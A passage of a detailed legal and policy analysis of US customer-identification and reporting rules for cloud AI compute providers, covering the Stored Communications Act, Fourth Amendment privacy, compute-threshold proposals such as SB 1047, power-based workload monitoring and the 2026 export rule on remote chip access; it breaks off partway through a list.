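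SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, also called the proposal inconsistent with the Act, as did the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024). BSA and the US-China Business Council raised the same conflict. Several of these groups represent companies that would have to file the reports, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Litt's support is stronger evidence because his former job was to advise intelligence agencies on what the law allowed them to collect.

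The fourth step is slightly stronger than originally presented, because the ban's current wording on customer records is a quarter-century newer than the emergency-powers law. Congress added that wording in 2001, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

### How Commerce could answer

The Commerce Department has not issued a final rule, which is where an agency normally responds to comments. Salgado and Litt found that neither the draft nor its explanation mentioned the conflict. They acknowledged that the department might have an answer, and there are several it could try.

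Commerce's best argument is that the emergency-powers law is specific enough to require these reports, because it expressly lets the president make people keep records of the transactions it regulates and furnish reports on them. But section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act has its own list of exceptions, and reports under emergency powers are not on it. Congress has added to that list before, allowing disclosures to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2003 and to certain foreign governments in 2018. A court would probably be reluctant to add another exception itself.

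Commerce might also point out that the Act covers only services offered "to the public". A GPU cloud that rents its whole capacity to a few chosen clients might not be covered, and the largest training runs are the most likely to involve privately negotiated deals. CDT recognised this limit when it said that IaaS providers would "usually" fall under the Act and suggested requiring reports only from those that do not. That would make the rule lawful but leave out the major general-purpose clouds, which sell to almost anyone.

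Consent is a more practical solution. The Act allows disclosure with the "lawful consent" of the customer, and a revised rule could tell providers to include this consent in their contracts. CDT thought that the consent exception did not apply, which is right for the present draft because it expects providers to notify customers about disclosures but does not require them to ask permission. It is less clear whether consent would count as lawful if the government made it a condition of renting the chips. The Berlin start-up could probably consent for itself, but its 30 percent shareholder is not the customer and might have no say, even though the report would include their home address.

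The rules for resellers may leave a further gap. The Act lets a provider give customer records to anyone other than a governmental entity, so a reseller can lawfully report to its American supplier. When the supplier forwards the report to the government, it could argue that the person named in it is the reseller's customer, not its own. One could reply that the report also concerns the reseller's account, and the reseller certainly is the supplier's customer. If the supplier's argument succeeded, a foreigner who rented through a reseller would have less protection than one who rented directly.

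None of these answers makes the draft lawful as it stands. A lawful version would need the customer's consent or a new exception from Congress, unless it left out most large providers. Commerce could instead ask for reports that do not identify customers, and then seek legal process in cases that raise concern.

The duty to keep records is less likely to conflict with the Act, because section 2702 restricts what a provider may "divulge", not what it may store. CDT said that this duty raised no concern about legality under the Act, although it objected on privacy grounds. Another of the proposal's duties, the annual certificate, could still cause problems. It would ask for any available information on the "nature" of each unverified foreign account, and a detailed answer might itself disclose a customer's record.

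Retaining customer data still carries risks despite the Act. The Global Network Initiative warned that providers holding large amounts of it would attract government orders as well as hackers. The rules on legal process determine how easily officials could obtain such an order.

### Which legal process opens which record

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, section 2703, sorts customer information into categories, which apply to the start-ups' files roughly as follows.

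| What officials want | What they need | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, start date, types of service, session times, temporarily assigned network address | Subpoena | No advance approval from a judge; an agency needs a statute that lets it issue one |
| Other customer records, such as the list of actions in an access log | Court order | Specific facts that make the records look relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation |
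| Code, training data and other stored content | Warrant, in practice | Probable cause, and a judge's approval |
| Subscriber details for a terrorism or counter-intelligence inquiry | National security letter | Relevance to the inquiry; no judge |
| A freeze on existing records | Preservation request | None, but officials need one of the other tools to see the records |

Officials can always use a stronger tool than they need, so a warrant will also open the records that a subpoena reaches.

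The access log does not fit in a single row. CDT thought that the IP addresses in the proposed reports might require a court order. A prosecutor could answer that session times and temporarily assigned network addresses are on the subpoena list. The list does not cover a record of everything an engineer did after logging in, so most of the distinctive information in the Berlin start-up's 1,800 entries would probably require a court order.

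Details of a training run are not on the subpoena list either, except perhaps the dates and the type of service. To get the rest from a provider, officials would ordinarily need an order tied to an ongoing criminal investigation, and training a large model is not a crime. Commerce therefore could not use a subpoena, even one about a single named customer, to get everything that providers would report automatically under section 7.308.

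The row for stored content includes the words "in practice" because the statute is weaker than the usual rule. It still allows officials to get some content from a computing service with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer. A related provision drops the warrant requirement for communications stored for more than 180 days. McCutcheon (2024), in *Impractical and Unconstitutional*, argues that the 180-day rule violates the Constitution. The federal appeals court that covers Ohio had already held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government needs a warrant to obtain emails from a provider.

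CDT mentions national security letters as another lawful way to get subscriber details from a remote computing service, which may be too broad. The main statute on these letters, 18 USC 2709, applies to providers of "wire or electronic communication service" and does not mention remote computing. A cloud company that also carries messages would be covered, but a company that only rents out GPUs might have grounds to object.

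Officials do not have to notify a customer when they obtain records, as opposed to content. The provider is often free to tell the customer, but a court can forbid it, so the customer may never find out. Kris (2026), in *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act*, points out that customers who do not know about a demand cannot assert their rights against it. He proposes letting them appoint an independent "data proxy" in advance, whom the provider could notify with a court's permission.

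The duty to preserve records on request is narrower than the proposed retention duty. If an investigator asks a provider on 1 March 2027 to preserve the Berlin start-up's records, the provider must keep the records it has then for 90 days, until 30 May. A renewed request extends this to 28 August. The provider does not have to create new logs or recover deleted ones. The U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (section 2713) applies this duty even to records the provider stores abroad.

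The request affects one account for up to 180 days, while the proposal's two-year rule would cover every foreign customer. Only the two-year rule would help an investigator who learned of an attack after the provider would normally have deleted its logs.

### What protects the Ohio and Berlin customers

| US law | Ohio start-up and its staff | Berlin start-up and its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act | Protected | Protected on the same terms |
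| Fourth Amendment | Good protection for content, little for names and payments, unsettled for access logs | Probably none |
| Privacy Act of 1974 | Citizens and permanent residents, once a federal agency has the record | Almost none |
| State privacy statutes | Depends on the state where each person lives | None |

The Stored Communications Act refers to a "subscriber" or "customer" and has no nationality test. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court applied the Act to an Indian citizen's Hotmail account. Foreign customers have one small advantage, because a provider can ask a court to cancel a demand for the *content* of their communications if complying would break the law of a country that has a suitable agreement with the United States. Providers cannot use this procedure to challenge demands for names, payment data or logs.

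Section 7.308 is aimed at foreigners, so the Ohio start-up would not normally appear in a report. It might if it trained a model for a client in Berlin, because the reporting duty covers transactions "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. But the draft is inconsistent, because another clause exempts an account from all the rules once the provider has verified that the customer and its owners are US persons. The Ohio start-up would qualify for that exemption.

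The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, protects customers' records much less than their content. This is because, under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose their constitutional privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to the telephone numbers a person had dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The payment data in the Ohio file closely resembles the records in *Miller*.

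*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. The court held that police had conducted a search when they obtained seven days of records showing which mobile phone masts a suspect's phone had used. It reasoned that such records reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and that people don't truly choose to share them because they can hardly live without a phone.

The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026, holding by six votes to three that police conducted a search when they obtained location data from Google, even though the data covered only about two hours. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police had got a warrant for Google's location records on every phone nearby. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then fuller data on nine, and finally three names. The justices left a lower court to decide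 whether the warrant was valid.

Each Ohio engineer leaves 20 entries a day in the access log, each with an IP address that can indicate location. The phone records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 location points a day, and Google's service recorded a position about 720 times a day, to within roughly 20 metres. An IP address usually gives a much less exact location. But the court refused to make protection depend on the quantity of information, so a short or sparse log would not be outside the Fourth Amendment for that reason alone.

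The kind of record matters more. The majority compared Google's location history to emails and documents, because users consult it as a personal journal and can edit it. The Ohio start-up's code and training data would fit that comparison well. The access log is a harder case because it is partly the provider's own security record, and some customers, such as those of AWS, cannot edit theirs. An engineer who signs in to a business account has also made a more deliberate choice than someone who carries a phone. On balance, *Smith* looks closer than *Chatrie*, but a court could reasonably disagree.

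Lawyers disagree about how much of the third-party doctrine is left. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) concludes that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law, though their reach is shrinking. It notes that Justice Alito's dissent placed purchase histories and payment logs squarely within the doctrine but warned that the majority's reasoning could eventually protect them too. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) is more doubtful that the doctrine can survive for digital information. Not all state courts have moved in that direction. The lawyer William Fallon cites *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records.

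The Berlin engineers may not be able to use any of these cases. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A search of records in an American data centre is somewhat different, but the court relied largely on the man's lack of voluntary ties to the United States, and a cloud contract is a weak tie. A German founder who lived and worked in Ohio would have a much stronger claim.

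The Privacy Act of 1974 regulates how federal agencies handle records about individuals and often lets people see and correct their own. It could apply only after Commerce had received a report. The Act defines an individual as a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, so it excludes both companies and the Berlin shareholder. It also excludes the German founder in Ohio on a work visa, who would count as a US person under the 2024 proposal. The Judicial Redress Act, signed in February 2016, gives citizens of some allied countries limited rights under the Privacy Act, but these mainly concern law enforcement records that come from those countries and probably would not cover an American provider's report to Commerce.

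State privacy statutes add little protection. California's gives rights to California residents, including business contacts, but not to people who live in Ohio or Berlin and use a Californian provider. Most other state statutes exclude people acting for an employer, such as the engineers in both start-ups. Ohio had not passed a comprehensive privacy statute by the end of 2025. State statutes also commonly let a company disclose data when federal law requires it.

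State constitutions can protect privacy more than the US Constitution does. McCutcheon notes that several states have rejected the third-party doctrine under their own constitutions. Those rulings restrain state and local police, but they would not stop a federal department from collecting reports.

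## Two proposals limited to the largest compute customers

US privacy law does little to stop a provider from storing customer records, and it protects the Berlin engineers less than the Ohio engineers once officials ask for those records. A rule that left out small customers would help both groups equally. Egan and Heim proposed such a rule in 2023. California's legislature passed another in August 2024 as part of an AI safety bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Both proposals would cover only customers who rent far more computing than either start-up does.

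### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to make compute providers identify any customer who rents enough computing to train a "frontier" model, a highly capable general-purpose model that could have dangerous abilities. They suggested an initial threshold equal to the number of operations used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so they reasoned that any customer above it could afford to comply.

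Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They might lower it if better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

Each provider would keep a running total of every customer's chip-hours, with internal warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. It would complete its checks before the customer reached the threshold, and cut off access if it had not. Egan and Heim expected few customers to reach the threshold unexpectedly, because anyone who needs thousands of chips usually has to book ahead and negotiate with a sales team. They also expected most customers to fall far below the threshold and a few far above it. That is plausible given the cost of frontier training, but they offered no usage data to support it.

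The file on a customer above the threshold would contain more personal data than the one in the 2024 Commerce draft. It would include each beneficial owner's date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. Commerce deliberately left out the identification number. The provider would also ask what the computing was for and record each decision to supply or refuse it.

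A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would have to report customers who matched one. Possible warning signs include an unclear source of funding, appearing on a sanctions list, or IP addresses in a "country of concern". American and German customers would go through the same checks, but foreign ties could lead to a report. Egan and Heim suggested creating the scheme by executive order, which would leave these reports open to the same objection under the Stored Communications Act as the reports Commerce has proposed.

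US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules for more than a decade, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Drawing on this history, Egan and Heim recommended substantial fines for deliberate violations. They also suggested rewards for whistleblowers.

One of their recommendations would weaken the scheme's main advantage for privacy. They saw an opportunity to combine the scheme with Order 13984, so that "light touch" checks would apply to all customers and full checks only to those above the threshold. The Ohio and Berlin start-ups would then both have to identify themselves after all, though they would hand over less information.

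### What billing records can show

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an audit could use the billing records on which the scheme depends. The provider would calculate each customer's total and send it twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor. Their formula includes utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice:

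operations = number of chips × maximum operations per second × utilisation × seconds

With 40 percent utilisation, a 30-day rental by either start-up comes to:

64 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in both Order 14110 and SB 1047 is about 1,500 times higher. At this rate, either company would need 125 years to reach it. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 34 percent utilisation, to reach it in 90 days. The rounded chip speed used here gives about 38,000, which is still almost 600 times what the start-ups rent.

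Avellar and Grunewald would let a provider that cannot measure utilisation assume a default value. Assuming 100 percent does not harm small customers, but it could more than double the estimate for a customer near the threshold and trigger checks that should not apply to that customer.

Billing records show the total computing that a customer rented, not the size of its largest training run. Egan and Heim note that developers try out many versions of a model during development, so the total could be two to four times what the final run needs. Customers also use the same kinds of chips for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). A company with a popular chatbot could therefore cross the threshold without training a large model.

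The provider can learn a little more from the order, such as how the customer wants the chips networked. It can also ask what the customer is doing, but Egan and Heim concede that it would struggle to verify the answer without seeing the customer's code or data.

### Measuring workloads without reading customer data

Researchers have since found ways to learn more from electricity use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used only the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip to tell AI training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy. Their result suggests that power monitoring alone can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, at least on one chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had concluded a few months earlier that it could not.

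In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the current drawn by GPUs can show that an operator is running only the work it declares. A detection model learned the electrical pattern of permitted work, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and tried five ways of disguising training. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training. When Kimpson hid training by alternating it with declared inference, the model detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

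The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for every chip, a single start-up's rental would produce a great many:

46,080 GPU-hours ÷ 8.8 ≈ 5,200 false alarms a month

One alarm is far too few to establish a rate, and a provider could wait to act until several chips gave the same result. Even so, the method would need much more testing before anyone reported a customer based on its results.

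Monitoring of this kind can still invade privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover details of AI models and users' text. A provider that stored raw recordings of every chip's current would therefore create a new sensitive record. It would be safer to keep only the result, such as "inference" or "training", and delete the recording.

Another approach is to measure computing in the hardware itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2025) describes meters built into chips to track computing, and confidential computing that lets customers prove a specific fact about a job without revealing their code or data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) proposes special processors that would issue verifiable "receipts"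 for what the AI chips had processed. Other processors could combine these receipts into a broader statement, for instance that no training run had passed a threshold.

This would suit a privacy-minded regulator well, because the regulator would receive an answer without the customer file. The designs still have gaps, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might hide extra computing in inputs presented as training data. For now, chip-hours remain the most practical measure.

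### California's computing-cluster clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly regulated AI developers, but section 22604 placed duties on anyone who operated a "computing cluster". The bill defined this as a set of machines with fast network connections that could be used to train AI and had a maximum capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per GPU, that means 100,000 GPUs. A provider with a few thousand GPUs would have had no duties under the section.

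The duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model". Until 2027 this meant a model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The definition also included a covered model fine-tuned, or trained further, with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency would then set new computing thresholds each year, and the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

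| | Egan and Heim's scheme | SB 1047, section 22604 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Those at or above the computing used for leading models | Those using enough computing to train a covered model |
| Identity | Company papers, directors and board; personal details of key staff and beneficial owners | Customer's identity and business purpose; the email address and telephone details used to verify identity |
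| Payment | No list of payment details, but unclear funding is a warning sign | Means and source of payment, including any bank, card number, account number, transaction identifier or cryptocurrency wallet |
| Logins | No general duty to keep a log | IP addresses used for access or administration, with the date and time of each action |
| Time limit | None given | Seven years for "appropriate records of actions taken under this section" |
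| Government access | Reports on high-risk customers | Attorney General, on request |
| Cutting off a customer | Provider ends access if checks are incomplete; government can order a halt | Provider must be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer is using to train or run models |

The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Each time the customer came back for the same amount of computing, the operator had to validate the information and repeat the assessment.

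The California clause treated American and foreign customers alike and did not require providers to record anyone's nationality or beneficial owners. Its payment and login fields closely resemble those in the Commerce draft, but it did not limit the login records to those connected with verifying ownership. Providers would therefore have had to record all administrator logins for the few customers it covered.

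The bill was unclear about how long the operator would have had to keep those logins. The seven-year rule applied to records of "actions taken under this section", which could mean the whole customer file or only evidence that the operator had followed its procedures. The separate clause on logins set no period, and the bill did not specify when the seven years began. A cautious operator would probably have kept everything for seven years, more than three times the minimum in the Commerce draft.

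The clause did not mention a subpoena or court order for the Attorney General's requests. But the Stored Communications Act restricts disclosures to both state and federal agencies, and SB 1047 did not apply where federal law preempted it. The Attorney General could probably have obtained an operator's written policies by asking, but would have needed legal process for most records that identified a customer.

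The shutdown duty was also limited. It required operators to have the capability to shut down but didn't list the circumstances in which they must use it. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction if someone broke the law. Cluster operators could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Fines of $50,000 or $100,000 would have done little to deter a company renting out $100 million of computing.

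One provision, unusually helpful for privacy, let operators set reasonable requirements for customers so that operators could avoid collecting personal information they would not otherwise hold. For example, a company could give a corporate contact address instead of an employee's name. But the provision was optional, and operators would still have had to record logins, which would have shown when individual engineers worked and often where.

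The two definitions also left a gap. A provider with 50,000 GPUs would have fallen below the cluster threshold, but a customer who rented all of them and ran them at 40 percent utilisation could have performed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 58 days. A rule based only on the customer's total operations would have closed the gap.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists the bill as defunct. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 1047 had described the cluster clause as a set of "know your customer" requirements. California's next major AI safety bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the clause. The Assembly's description of SB 53 covers incident reports, whistleblower protection and plans for a public computing cluster. SB 53 regulates the developers of frontier models, not the companies that rent them chips.

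### How many people a threshold leaves out

Suppose a large provider has 10,000 business customers. Five train frontier models and have 200 engineers each on their accounts. The other 9,995 resemble the Ohio and Berlin start-ups, with three engineers each. Every engineer takes 20 logged actions a day.

| | Rule covering every customer | Rule covering only the five largest |
|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts | 10,000 | 5 |
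| Engineers | 30,985 | 1,000 |
| Log entries in 30 days | About 18.6 million | 600,000 |

In this example the threshold removes 99.95 percent of the accounts and about 97 percent of the people. The second figure is lower because the largest customers have more staff, but it is still a far larger reduction than any other limit considered so far would achieve. The Commerce draft would require a full file on the Berlin start-up because it is foreign. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would exclude both start-ups, regardless of location.

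The provider might still keep the other logs for security, but it would be free to delete them when it no longer needed them. This would also make it easier for the provider to comply with the GDPR's storage limits for European customers.

The reduction is worthwhile only if the rule still serves its purpose. A threshold suits the oversight of very large training runs, but it would do almost nothing about hackers. A blocked company could still rent a modest number of export-controlled chips unnoticed.

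### Customers near the line

The choice of counting period matters most for medium-sized customers. A company that rents 6,400 GPUs continuously, 100 times as many as the Berlin start-up, would accumulate 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 15 months, even if it spent the whole time training small models or answering users' questions. If the count restarted every quarter, the company would reach only about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> each time and never reach the threshold.

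Neither Egan and Heim nor SB 1047 specifies the period over which a customer's computing should be counted. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a limit on GPU-hours per quarter, which would spare this company but could miss a slow training run that lasted longer than a quarter. Heim and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer with an unusually large cluster would then attract attention early. Staying for years would not be enough to draw attention to a customer with a modest cluster.

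An early warning at 50 percent of the threshold slightly widens the group of customers covered. At that point, the provider could ask only whether the customer expects to reach the threshold, and request passports and other information later.

### Falling costs and better models

Fixed thresholds cover more customers as computing becomes cheaper. Egan and Heim expected the computing needed for leading models to keep doubling every six to twelve months. If the Berlin start-up's use grew that fast, its monthly total would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in roughly five to eleven years. A threshold that exempts nearly everyone when a law passes could therefore cover ordinary companies later unless it is raised.

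SB 1047 tried to prevent this by adding the $100 million test. At 40 percent utilisation, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 69 million GPU-hours, so the two tests meet at this price:

$100 million ÷ 69 million GPU-hours ≈ $1.44 per GPU-hour

If the hourly price fell to $1, a model trained with exactly this much computing would cost only $69 million and fall outside the definition, however capable it was. Faster chips at the same price would have the same effect. The dollar test protects smaller companies from the rule, but it can also exempt models the rule was meant to cover.

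Better algorithms create the opposite pressure, since lowering the threshold to keep up with them brings in more customers who have nothing to do with dangerous models. Developers can also improve results after training by using more compute when a model answers a question. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that dangerous use of this kind may not always be large enough for a cloud provider to notice.

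The same paper considers selecting customers by suspected misuse instead of size. For models that a provider hosts, an automated system could keep and inspect particular logs only after a highly precise test pointed to something like pathogen development. This would store less data than blanket retention, but the system would have to examine what customers were doing, which is more intrusive than counting their chip-hours.

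### Splitting use among providers

Customers might split a job to stay below the threshold, as some people broke up their bank transactions after the US government required reports on those above $10,000. A provider can add up the compute used by accounts that it knows belong to the same customer, but not the compute that the customer rents from other providers.

Heim and colleagues think that splitting the largest models across providers would be hard. If each new generation needs ten times as much computing as the last, and the threshold is just above the current one, a developer would have to spread the next model over more than ten providers. Few providers have enough chips, and coordinating the work would be difficult. This is a good argument about a model at ten times the threshold, but a developer could split a model only slightly above the threshold between two providers and stay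 under the limit at each.

Providers could compare customer lists, although US competition law may restrict what they share. Egan and Heim suggest asking the government for guidance on this and using private set intersection. This cryptographic method lets companies find the names their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Avellar and Grunewald also think the audits they propose would need a system for sharing information among providers.

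### Whether everyone must still be logged

Some threshold proposals would still have providers keep records on every user. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require identity checks only for users above a set amount of computing, but it would also have cloud providers log all access and usage patterns under each user's identity. This logging would keep the Berlin start-up's 1,800 monthly log entries and remove most of the threshold's privacy benefit.

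Chip-hours are enough to find out which customers have crossed the threshold. The provider can therefore keep one running total for each account and discard the detailed usage data once it is no longer needed for billing.

Detecting a customer that splits its use across accounts is harder, because someone has to recognise that the accounts belong to the same customer. A company registration number would be enough in simple cases and contains little personal information. Shell companies are more difficult, since each has its own number and the owners' names may be the only link between them. Collecting those names from every small customer would require much of the record-keeping that the threshold was meant to avoid.

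A second, lower threshold could limit that problem. If providers asked for owners' names only above 1 percent of the main threshold, a developer would need at least 100 accounts to reach the main threshold's total compute without naming its owners. The Ohio and Berlin start-ups, at about 0.07 percent each, would still not have to name their shareholders.

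## US export rules on renting out AI chips

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security adopted an export control rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule requires a licence before such chips go to a data centre that will provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing, as defined by a threshold. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, while the public could still comment on it. Whether a customer counts as Chinese depends on where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so providers have a strong reason to find out who owns their customers and to keep evidence that they asked.

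### From shipping chips to renting them out

Export controls cover goods, software and technology that cross borders, and it was long unclear how they applied to renting a distant computer. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in another country. *Remote Access Security Act*, an article from the data-centre services company Introl, gives the example of INF Tech, which rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia.

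For chip sales, the bureau had already begun to look at a buyer's headquarters as well as its address. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The regulations treat Hong Kong as part of China. Below, "listed country" means any of these places. The bureau restated the requirement in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) attributes this guidance to confusion over whether the requirement still applied after the AI Diffusion Rule ended.

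The bureau had issued that rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights, or trained parameters, of some advanced AI models. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removes most of it. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026), the Trump administration still applied many of the framework's "know your customer" requirements in deals with individual countries and companies.

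In January 2026 the bureau ended its presumption that it would refuse licences to send certain mid-range AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews applications case by case instead. One condition is "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. If the buyer will rent the chips out, the exporter must disclose every remote user in a restricted country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*. On that description, the exporter would have to name a Shanghai cloud's customers in Shanghai to the US government, but not the Berlin start-up if it rented the same chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the licence terms as difficult to audit and enforce.

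The November rule goes further, but its licence requirement still attaches to the chips rather than to remote access. Someone needs a licence to ship chips to a data centre for the restricted use, or to switch chips already there to that use. Wiley Rein therefore concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, overstates this by describing the rule as treating remote access as an export.

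Whether the rule applies therefore depends partly on where the chips are. The export regulations define an "in-country" transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. If an American provider buys chips and installs them in Ohio, renting them to a Chinese company involves no export, re-export or in-country transfer, so the rental appears to fall outside the rule. Both start-ups could face ownership questions if they rented GPUs in Frankfurt, but they would not face them under this rule if they rented in Ohio.

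### What 12,000,000 means in chips

The rule applies when a data centre provides more than 12,000,000 of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies from listed countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes TPP as the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The regulations also take account of how many bits each number in the calculation has:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

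If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the regulations use the highest result of multiplying speed by bit length. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits it is twice as fast, so the result is the same. Manufacturers often advertise double these speeds, which the chips reach by skipping zeros, but the regulations exclude that gain.

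| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | 64 chips as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 2.7% |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 8.4% |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 574 | 11% |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 | 19% |

Either start-up would be well below the threshold even if a Chinese group owned it. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were B200s, they totalled about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

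The low-volume exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule was more generous and would have let exporters ship up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to a single recipient, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), or about 1,700 H100s. The two limits are not strictly comparable, because the older one covered annual shipments and the new one covers the capacity available to certain customers.

Unlike the training thresholds in earlier US proposals, TPP measures speed, so it does not accumulate over time. A customer with 700 H200s stays below 12,000,000 however long it keeps them. A customer with 758 could perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, roughly a fortieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> used in Order 14110 and SB 1047. The export threshold is low because it is meant to limit ordinary AI work by companies from listed countries as well as the largest training runs.

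Companies will need to know whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all listed-country customers together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) refers to an "aggregate" provided to "companies", while Wiley Rein writes of computing provided to "an entity". The bureau's own explanation uses both the singular and the plural. The choice has large consequences for privacy. If each customer has its own limit, a provider can ignore anyone renting fewer than 334 B200s. If the limit is shared, 12 Chinese-owned customers with 64 H200s each would exceed it:

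12 × 64 × 15,832 ≈ 12.2 million

The shared reading seems more likely, because the rule also combines capacity across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. If a provider rents 400 H200s to Chinese companies at each of two sites, each site is at about 6.3 million TPP, but if the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the provider needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves listed-country customers from the rest. To do this, a provider would have to sort its customers by headquarters before assigning them machines.

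### What the rule requires

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which again includes awareness that something is highly probable. The export regulations allow officials to infer that awareness from evidence that a company consciously ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them, so a provider cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask about a customer's parent company.

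According to its summary, the rule also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, covering "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in listed countries. This is wider than the test for a licence. Suppose the Berlin start-up's 30 percent shareholder moved to Shanghai. The company would still have its headquarters in Berlin and no parent company, so its computing would not count towards the threshold. But the provider would apparently have to look into the shareholding, and would then have an individual's name and country of residence on file.

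In other respects, the headquarters test depends less on individuals than the 2024 proposal does. The nationality of engineers or founders is irrelevant, so an independent Berlin company founded by Chinese citizens would not meet the test. The test also does not favour American companies. An Ohio company wholly owned by a group in Shenzhen would meet it, even though the company is organised under US law.

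Three features of the rule could lead a provider to ask about more than its immediate customer's parent:

- The rule covers indirect access. A provider that rents to a reseller would need some assurance about the reseller's customers.
- Computing "for" a listed-country company counts as well as computing provided to one. If the Berlin start-up trained a model for a client in Shenzhen, a company register would not reveal it.
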